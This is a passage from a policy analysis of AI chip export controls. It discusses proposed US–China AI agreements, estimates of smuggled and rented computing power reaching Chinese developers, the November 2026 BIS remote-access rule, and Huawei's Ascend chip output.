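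The controls may also make an agreement harder to verify. People outside China can use sales records to count the chips that Chinese developers buy from Nvidia. Inspectors counting Huawei chips need access to Chinese factories and have to trust Chinese records of past production. Plan A assumes that Beijing would grant this access, but a shared supply chain would make that access less important.

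### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Any agreement that used chips to put pressure on outsiders would need the countries that make chips and chip-making machines to act together. The United States and its allies coordinated their export controls during the Cold War through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which they set up in Paris in 1949. Its members, eventually seventeen, kept common lists of weapons and advanced civilian technology that they wouldn't freely sell to the Soviet bloc.

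A CoCom member needed the consent of all the others to make an exception for a restricted item, so the United States could block a French or Japanese sale. This probably helped keep Soviet computers and chips years behind Western ones, though Soviet central planning also held them back. But members also had to agree unanimously to add an item to the lists, and no treaty bound them. Britain dropped CoCom's stricter embargo on China in 1957 despite American objections. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, and their governments didn't stop them.

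The members dissolved CoCom in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, is much weaker. Its 42 members, which include Russia but not China, update its control lists by consensus, but each decides for itself whether to approve a sale, and the others cannot veto it. Because of the consensus rule, Russia could block new entries aimed partly at itself after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States and several like-minded countries then agreed on controls outside the arrangement. In September 2024 the United States published these controls, which cover quantum computers and some chip-making tools, and exempted exports to countries with matching rules.

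An AI agreement would have to change its rules more often than either body did, because the computing power needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. Scher and colleagues would therefore start with only the United States and China on the agreement's governing council, so that few governments could block a change. This would speed up decisions, but the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Koreans would have to enforce rules they hadn't helped write. Astral Codex Ten describes the countries that make AI chips, other than the United States and China, as client states on "very short leashes". The European campaign against the MATCH Act suggests that the Dutch, at least, don't see themselves that way.

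### Cheating and collapse

Plan A assumes that both sides will hide as many chips as they can. It calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of a country's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and it aims to finish the work on safety before then.

The agreement might also collapse. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, considers this a bigger risk than a secret project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the START nuclear treaty of 1991 as perhaps the closest precedent. Russia suspended participation in its latest successor, New START, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. If an AI agreement ended the same way, both sides could be left with far more chips than they had when it began.

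Plan A would therefore let each side destroy the chips the other had added. Each could hold a remote switch for the other's data centres, or the Americans could build in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. It is hard to imagine either government agreeing to this.

NIPP (2026), an American nuclear-strategy think tank, rejects the comparison with arms control. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, and that China gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. Supporters can reply that they propose to count chips, not AI systems, and that China would have to slow down too. But they accept that China would gain something. Plan A expects Beijing to agree partly because it is behind and would welcome an enforced tie, and Scher and colleagues concede that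 their proposal gives up the American lead.

### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in just over four years, and sixteen H100s in a basement could train it in eighteen days. A single discovery can also speed up this decline by years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven.

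This is why the MIRI proposal restricts research as well as chips. It describes this as undesirable, but estimates that the rules would affect only thousands or tens of thousands of people. Plan A would slow work on algorithms without stopping researchers from sharing ideas. In the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic called this inadequate and wanted penalties for spreading new discoveries. A defender of the plan replied that such penalties would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Both have a point, and an agreement that does not restrict research probably cannot last very long.

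### American opposition

President Trump is a more immediate obstacle. In November 2026 he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the AI dialogue and incident channel he and Xi Jinping agreed on in September have no means of verification or enforcement.

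Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more afraid of losing control of AI, which would make a pause more attractive to them. But their evidence includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. There is more support in Congress, where seventeen Democratic senators asked Trump in September to seek common testing rules with China and to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

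Supporters of an agreement mostly accept that neither government is ready to sign one. They want a plan ready in case an accident changes leaders' minds, and some of the preparation has to start before then. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to develop. Fist and colleagues, who are unsure whether slowing AI down is a good idea, still recommend speeding up that work.

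## How much restricted computing power still reaches Chinese developers

Export controls on chips can hold back Chinese developers, or give Washington bargaining power, only if they keep a large amount of computing power out of those developers' reach. Critics say too much still gets through for the controls to do either. Smugglers carry restricted chips into China, some Chinese companies have bought them through subsidiaries abroad, and others rent time on them in foreign data centres. Renting probably supplies more computing power than smuggling, though smuggling gets most of the attention, and Washington largely tolerated renting until November 2026.

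### Two ways to estimate smuggling

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips. The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power worldwide. It puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch AI separately modelled how chips leave the legitimate supply chain and how they then reach users in China.

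The diversion model starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say have gone missing outside China. These come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nine-tenths of them. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, though Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Prosecutors had not proved most of the allegations in court when Epoch AI published, and in the Supermicro indictment they state outright only that $510 million worth of servers reached China.

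Epoch AI adjusts the total from known smuggling cases downward, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. It guesses that investigators have found about 25% of the total, with a range of 10 to 80%, though a footnote gives the range as 10 to 60%. There is no good evidence on detection rates for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Epoch AI's estimate of how much computing power was smuggled into China depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detected. The estimate can be roughly reproduced by assuming that 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China. If investigators found 80% of all smuggling, the total would be about 160,000 H100-equivalents. At 25% it would be 520,000, and at 10% it would be 1.3 million. The full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

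The resale model starts from the grey market inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and dealers advertise. Reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* each found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells, assuming 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips each for 2024. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Epoch AI then adds chips that users import without a dealer, which it estimates are about 18% of the total. Through 2025, the model gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

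Epoch AI combines the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model. Their rough agreement is somewhat reassuring, but they aren't fully independent because they share several cases. Averaging them also treats their errors as unrelated, which narrows the range, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

### Why the estimates differ

CNAS made an earlier estimate for 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk extended it to 2025. The table gives the medians from Epoch AI's comparison. The annual figures don't add up exactly to the totals, partly because adding the medians of lopsided ranges doesn't give the median of their sum.

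| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| ChinaTalk, building on CNAS | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's total is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's because Epoch AI counts about 23% more chips and assumes that the average chip is nearly 20% more powerful. For 2024, it estimates that smugglers carried more H100s and H200s, and fewer of the older A100s, than CNAS estimated. For 2025, it estimates that about half the chips came from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

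These estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS assumptions about dealers. They are also sensitive to single cases. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro case became public.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a rack of B300s, a recent Blackwell chip, sold for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026, against $600,000 elsewhere. That is nearly five times the normal price, while Epoch AI puts the usual grey-market price at up to twice the manufacturer's. Rising demand explains part of the increase, but nobody would pay that much if smugglers could bring in as many racks as buyers wanted, so the controls must be restricting supply.

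### Smuggled chips in China's total

Epoch AI says its estimate of smuggled computing power would be about a third of China's total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, gives a much smaller share, mostly because its total also includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The table shows ChinaTalk's tally in H100-equivalents, first with its own smuggling figure and then with Epoch AI's.

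| Source of computing power | ChinaTalk | With Epoch AI's smuggling figure |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 660,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 904,000 |
| **Owned in China** | **1.82 million** | **2.02 million** |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 1.03 million |
| **Total** | **2.84 million** | **3.05 million** |
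| Smuggled share of chips owned | 25% | 33% |
| Smuggled share of total | 16% | 22% |

ChinaTalk concludes that China has access to more than an eighth of the world's computing power, based on a worldwide stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Without rented chips, the share would be about a tenth or slightly less. In both versions of the tally, smuggled and rented chips together make up just over half of the computing power available to Chinese developers.

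A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, bases its estimate on the computing power that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. It also gets about 2.8 million, and the two authors didn't share their numbers until they had finished. The second author concedes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

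A Chinese official said in a speech that the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the official was counting 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far below the estimates for chips inside China. The official figure may leave out some smuggled chips.

A count of chips overstates usable computing power if some of the chips have broken or don't work well together. Nvidia won't service smuggled hardware, and ChinaTalk says it is unclear how much of it companies can use in large clusters. ChinaTalk's tally also doesn't subtract chips that have burned out.

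### The routes that leave a paper trail

Some smuggling shows up in public records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government documents and Southeast Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were bundled into larger contracts, and most buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

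C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on the way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the price the universities paid, about $30,000 per chip, that would be around 450 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate.

The study is therefore better evidence about who buys the chips and which countries they pass through than about how many there are. A few dozen chips can matter to a military laboratory with a small project, but they won't train a leading language model. The cases that matter for that involve thousands of servers and usually need a company that looks like a legitimate buyer. C4ADS found that Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, has a complicated ownership structure and owners who may have ties to China.

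### Purchases by overseas subsidiaries

BIS has required a licence for chip sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries since November 2023. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement for the most powerful chips into a new section that required licences worldwide. In May 2025, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the new rule, so exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement still applied.

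BIS took a year to give a clear answer. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, states that the requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says the guidance resolved an ambiguity that the rollback had created.

Nobody outside the industry seems to know how many chips went to Chinese subsidiaries in the meantime, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* calls the number unclear. The guidance stopped further sales but let legitimate data centres keep using and servicing the chips they already had. ChinaTalk's figure for rented chips may include some of these purchases, because it counts clusters that Chinese companies built for themselves abroad.

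### Renting chips abroad

In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described Chinese companies' rentals of chips abroad as neither clandestine nor illicit. It reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's capacity under contracts of five to seven years.

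ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rented about 1.03 million H100-equivalents in early 2026, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up known and reported projects, then multiplied the total to account for undiscovered ones. None of the four big American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power served Chinese customers.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese customers rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper limit starts from the about 20 million sold worldwide since 2022. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million. Removing what the leading American AI companies use leaves about 11 million, and further deductions leave 9 million available to rent. Chinese customers would reach that limit only if they rented every chip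 on the open market. The lower limit comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it.

These figures go out of date quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that Tencent has since arranged to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia. If they perform like the B200, which Epoch AI rates at about 2.5 H100s, the contract would supply about 250,000 H100-equivalents.

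By November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put rented chips at about a fifth of China's computing power, compared with more than a third in April. The lower share seems to reflect a higher estimate of the total, not a fall in renting. ChinaTalk also estimated that rented clusters made up a third of the computing power China could use to train its most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

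Evidence since April suggests that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk argued that month that delays in sending data over long distances probably prevented it. A training run takes place almost entirely inside the data centre, so the distance to Beijing makes little difference, and Carnegie's examples include training. ChinaTalk's November article also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. The laboratories could have obtained those chips only by renting or smuggling them.

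### The rule on remote access

BIS released its rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" on 16 November 2026 and published it in the Federal Register three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, and the agency is collecting comments until 19 January 2027.

The main provision limits how much computing power a data centre abroad can provide to Chinese companies before its chips need a licence. It also covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is Chinese, and companies from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. BIS will decide licence applications case by case, and the usual exceptions don't apply.

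The limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. A B300 has a TPP of 54,000, so 223 of them exceed the limit. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that four of Nvidia's current racks, with 72 B300s each, are enough to exceed it. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan total 540 million TPP, 45 times the limit.

An operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's computing across several sites, because the rule adds up "linked data centers", meaning sites that share computing work over a network and operate as a single pool. Selling through a middleman doesn't avoid the limit either, because it applies to computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS reads this to include a customer from outside China that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies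 models to one. Read literally, that could cover an American AI company that rents chips in Japan and sells access to its models to a firm in Shanghai, though BIS may not have intended to go that far.

The requirement depends on what the sender knows, and export law counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge. BIS expects chip suppliers to obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knew about the Chinese users unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

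The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre operator in Osaka buys chips for Japanese customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. The operator has to apply even if another company imported the chips. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have a ninety-day period to get a licence, which ends on 17 February 2027. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't specify exactly which prohibition these operators would break without a licence.

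An exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. The system must do nothing else and may not generate new content, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption could spare a good deal of ordinary business for Chinese online retailers and video apps. But the same chips can train a language model, and BIS can't tell from the report what chips in Johor, Malaysia, are actually running.

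A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that BIS chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for a separate licence requirement because it thinks chips sent there are especially likely to end up in China. Officials will consider how good each country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with American investigators. American-owned buyers are exempt from this requirement but not from the limit on Chinese customers, so Oracle's data centres in Southeast Asia would need a licence to serve Tencent on the scale reported.

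The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own advanced chips made at foreign factories. According to ChinaTalk, factories could previously approve some of these orders by certifying the chips themselves.

### What the rule can reach

The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. A chip in Virginia hasn't been exported, so a Chinese company can still rent it under the published text. ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this. Until it does, the rule could push some Chinese customers towards American data centres, though American officials could inspect the machines there and demand customer records.

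BIS claims authority over data centre operators outside the United States based on the chips they use, so an operator that has never operated there can break American law by accepting a prohibited customer. CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, an older analysis from a Georgetown University research centre, concluded that BIS could not stop a foreign data centre from selling cloud computing in China if no Americans were involved. BIS has tried to get around this problem by regulating a transfer of chips instead of a sale of services. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this approach when the chips never move.

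BIS also now reads its 2023 ban on supplying chips "for" a Chinese company to cover any data centre where Chinese companies use more than half of the computing power. In BIS's view, the ban has always meant this, and companies that broke it should report themselves. This position is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice on cloud services, and a company facing a penalty for an old contract could argue that it had no fair warning.

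Nvidia told its cloud partners to give at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Tom's Hardware. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. Such a quota would let an operator narrowly pass the half-of-capacity test, but a large data centre could meet it and still far exceed the new 12 million TPP limit.

A growing cloud company needs to keep its access to Nvidia's chips, whatever it thinks of the legal arguments. An operator that already has all the chips it needs and a seven-year contract with a Chinese customer has much less to lose by ignoring the US government until its hardware wears out.

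The rule appears to have had some effect already. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that Asian operators were trying to sell spare capacity to American customers, and that the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The drop was only 7% and began before the rule came out, and the price was still well above the $4.55 of a year earlier. The figures come from a start-up that is building an exchange for computing power.

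### How BIS would learn of a breach

The agency can't look inside a foreign data centre, so it depends heavily on what companies tell it. Suppliers must keep records of their customers' checks and warn buyers that a later change of use needs permission. Their monthly reports on shipments to American-owned sites in the five listed countries must name the parties, product, quantity and destination. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia must also use Nvidia's tracking software to become its official partners, according to Tom's Hardware.

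All of this works best on companies that are trying to comply. Operators can give false answers, and even honest ones may not know that a customer is buying for somebody else. To detect either problem, BIS would need a tip from an employee or competitor, a discrepancy between shipping records and the machines on site, or help from the local government.

BIS can impose large penalties once it has evidence. Its *News and Updates* (2026) lists a $252 million penalty for Applied Materials, an American chip-equipment maker, over machines it sent to China through its South Korean subsidiary. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum. In June the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for supplying sensors and software to Huawei without a licence. Bosch had made these products outside the United States, so the case shows that BIS can collect from a foreign company under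 the foreign direct product rule.

But Bosch reported itself, and its shipments had gone on for four years. Applied Materials settled in February 2026 over shipments it made in 2021 and 2022. A penalty four years later can still deter a large company with a reputation to protect, but it has little effect on a shell company with no assets, and it can't stop a developer from training several generations of models in the meantime.

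The rule's effect also depends on whether BIS is willing to enforce it. BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year, according to ChinaTalk, and hasn't said how it will decide them, so officials could approve most of the existing contracts or almost none. The Commerce Department has to apply a rule that other parts of the government wrote, and critics accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of stalling action against smuggling. ChinaTalk also reports that Jensen Huang, a leading advocate of selling chips to China, resigned from Nvidia in a scandal involving Megaspeed, and that President Trump pressed the board to bring him back. The board reinstated him after eleven days.

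### Data that would narrow the estimates

The largest gap in the data is who rents which chips. ChinaTalk recommends that the government require cloud companies to identify their customers, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024, and make Nvidia disclose who uses its chips at foreign-owned data centres in Southeast Asia. If companies published totals by customers' home country, without naming the customers, analysts could replace King's range of 670,000 to 9 million with something close to a count.

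Smuggling is harder to measure because nobody knows what share of it goes undetected. More indictments would reveal more smuggled chips, but not how many remain hidden. Inspectors could estimate this by choosing foreign buyers at random and comparing the chips on site with the chips each one bought, as Nvidia did at Megaspeed. If 5% of the chips were missing across 100 randomly chosen buyers, analysts could estimate losses for the whole market without guessing a detection rate. Inspectors would still need to find out where the missing chips went, since some might be in another building or in a country other than China. The tracking requirement in the Chip Security Act could provide similar information for new chips.

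The November rule will give BIS some of this data, starting with the monthly reports and the licence applications from existing data centres. The agency could publish totals by country and type of chip without exposing any company's business.

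## Whether restriction speeds up China's own chip industry

Chinese developers can also replace the chips that American controls keep out with chips from Chinese companies. By ChinaTalk's tally, Chinese chips already supply about half of the AI computing power owned inside China. People who favour wide sales say the controls help China's chip industry grow and so create the competition Washington wants to avoid.

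### What would have to be true

Huawei's sales have grown quickly since 2022, but they might have grown anyway. Restriction has sped up China's chip industry only if Huawei and its suppliers now make more or better chips than they would have if the United States had kept selling to China.

American controls have opposing effects on China's chip industry. The ban on Nvidia's best chips leaves more customers for Huawei, while the bans on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limit what Huawei can make. If Huawei were short of customers, it would make more chips whenever Nvidia lost one. But if Huawei already sells everything it can make, extra demand raises its prices and profits, and output grows only after that money has paid for new factories.

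The case for selling also assumes that new sales would reverse the effect, which they can do only if Beijing lets the chips in.

### Chinese policy before 2022

Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the October 2022 controls. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and its 2015 plan, Made in China 2025, came with a target of 70% self-sufficiency in chips by 2025. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, note that the government's 2017 AI plan named hardware as one of the country's weaknesses. Huawei launched its first Ascend chip for training in 2019.

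These policies had not achieved much by 2022. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to Blablová and Rahman, and Jensen Huang put its share at 50% in May 2025. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a 2025 SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, estimates that Huawei's spending on chip-making tools rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer of these tools.

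American policy is the obvious explanation for that spending, and it includes more than the 2022 chip controls. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC in 2020, so the company needed Chinese factories whether or not Nvidia kept selling in China. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that the controls correlate with faster Chinese chip production, but a correlation can't separate their effect from that of the earlier restrictions on Huawei.

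### Huawei's output in 2026

The most detailed estimate of Huawei's output comes from Epoch AI's 2026 study of the company's roadmap. Memory is the scarcest component, so Epoch AI estimated how much Huawei could get from each source, then calculated how many chips that memory could equip.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese |
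| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |
| **Total** | **1.5 million** | |

Both versions of the Ascend 950 have about half the processing power of an H100, and the older 910C has about three-quarters. The chips in the table therefore come to roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's total of 880,000. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, it would be at most 6%.

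About two-fifths of Huawei's total depends on foreign memory. The figures for smuggled memory are especially uncertain because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue.

### Memory now, performance later

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) keeps a chip's processor from sitting idle while it waits for data. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to make it in quantity. SemiAnalysis's estimates, which Epoch AI uses, have CXMT devoting 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

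The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but gave companies about a month to comply. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in that month, more than half of China's stockpile of 13 million. The stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

Prices suggest that a memory shortage is holding back production. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* reported in September that Huawei had raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan. Chinese chipmakers were paying several times the normal price for HBM on the grey market.

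Epoch AI also calculated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, and split Nvidia's lead into two parts.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The memory gap shrinks as CXMT expands, but the processors fall further behind. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, still can't buy extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, but denser transistors will contribute only about 20%. The rest has to come from putting larger dies, or more of them, into each package. Nvidia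 is also enlarging its packages, and its chips already have denser transistors.

Restrictions on memory therefore limit how many chips Huawei can make, and restrictions on lithography limit how powerful each one is. Easing the memory restrictions alone would not let Huawei catch up. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied it in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

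Huawei could still grow very fast. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI's rough calculation gives 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, several times all the computing power available to Chinese developers in early 2026. That would be a large industry, though still small compared with Nvidia. Huawei is also less far behind Nvidia in memory speed, which matters a great deal for running models. By that measure, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

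### Research that the controls have redirected

The controls seem to have changed what Chinese engineers work on. Since SMIC can't print much smaller transistors, Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This requires machines that bond wafers or dies very precisely, and American rules don't cover most of these machines. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of them, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. But the first Ascend chip with LogicFolding isn't due until 2030, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship stacked chips made on a much denser process in 2028.

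Huawei is also designing its own HBM. According to the Russian-language report *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), the Ascend 960 will move 9.6 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for Nvidia's B300. The report adds that the bonding method may reduce the number of working chips and raise costs.

In September, Huawei said it would launch the 960DT, the training version of its new Ascend AI chip, in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). The 960DT is now due three quarters earlier than previously scheduled (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026), but Huawei also admitted that it can't keep up with demand.

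### How much Chinese factories could make

McGuire and SemiAnalysis disagree more about Chinese factories than about Huawei's finished chips. McGuire thinks SMIC may be struggling to make good processors in quantity. SemiAnalysis thinks SMIC has ample capacity and that only memory limits Huawei's production. The table compares their estimates for 2026 with Epoch AI's. The last two percentages are calculated by converting SemiAnalysis's figures for the 910C and using Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia.

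| Estimate | Huawei's chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | Under 3% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million | About 4% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Under 4% |
| SemiAnalysis, Chinese HBM only | 250,000 to 300,000 | About 1% |
| SemiAnalysis, with no HBM shortage | Over 5 million | About 17% |

McGuire's aggressive case assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate McGuire knew of. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both put the number at about 800,000. McGuire's conclusion still holds because Nvidia's output is so much larger. Even in the aggressive case, Huawei's share falls to 2% in 2027. The Institute for Progress is more pessimistic about Huawei, putting its 2026 output at 1% to 2% of the American total, according to the Hudson Institute.

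The memory controls look more effective if SemiAnalysis is right about the factories. If SMIC could supply processors for five million chips and Huawei can finish only 1.5 million, Huawei is losing more than two-thirds of its potential output to the HBM shortage. For now, that loss probably outweighs any boost from the lack of competition. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has said demand at home is too high for large-scale exports. More Chinese customers therefore wouldn't help Huawei make more chips this year.

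The argument for selling is stronger over a longer period. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. Huawei can spend some of that money on factories. CXMT would also have had less reason to learn to make HBM if Samsung could still sell it freely in China. By 2030, the memory controls may have helped create a Chinese HBM industry that would otherwise have arrived later. But Washington could have avoided that only by continuing to allow HBM sales, which would have let Huawei make millions more chips in the meantime.

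### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei's past output is poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do, because many of its processors came from Taiwan. Huawei got around the controls by ordering about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, a Chinese company that was officially the customer. Analysts later found that the Sophgo dies matched those inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. According to Blablová and Rahman, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities, but maintains that it followed the rules.

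Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies this way. They also estimate that it shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, mostly the 910C, which uses two dies. Those chips contain about two million dies. If a fifth of the chips failed during packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have needed between 2.5 and 2.8 million dies. So TSMC's dies alone could have supplied every Ascend that Huawei shipped in those two years.

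SMIC made some of the dies, according to Patel and colleagues, but how many can't be inferred from the growth in Huawei's shipments from 2024 to 2025. That growth may reflect a failure to enforce the controls, so it doesn't prove that they stimulated Chinese factories.

The design of the Ascend 950 suggests that moving production to SMIC has been difficult. Huawei cut the size of each processor die from about 665 square millimetres to about 400, probably because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. At the defect rate in one Epoch AI illustration, about 18% of the larger dies would work, compared with 35% of the smaller ones. The 950 also has less total processing performance (TPP) than the 910C, which McGuire takes as a sign that TSMC may have made most or even all of the earlier processors.

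SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of 2026. Huawei's output in 2027 should therefore be the first good measure of what China can make without them.

### What happened to the H200s

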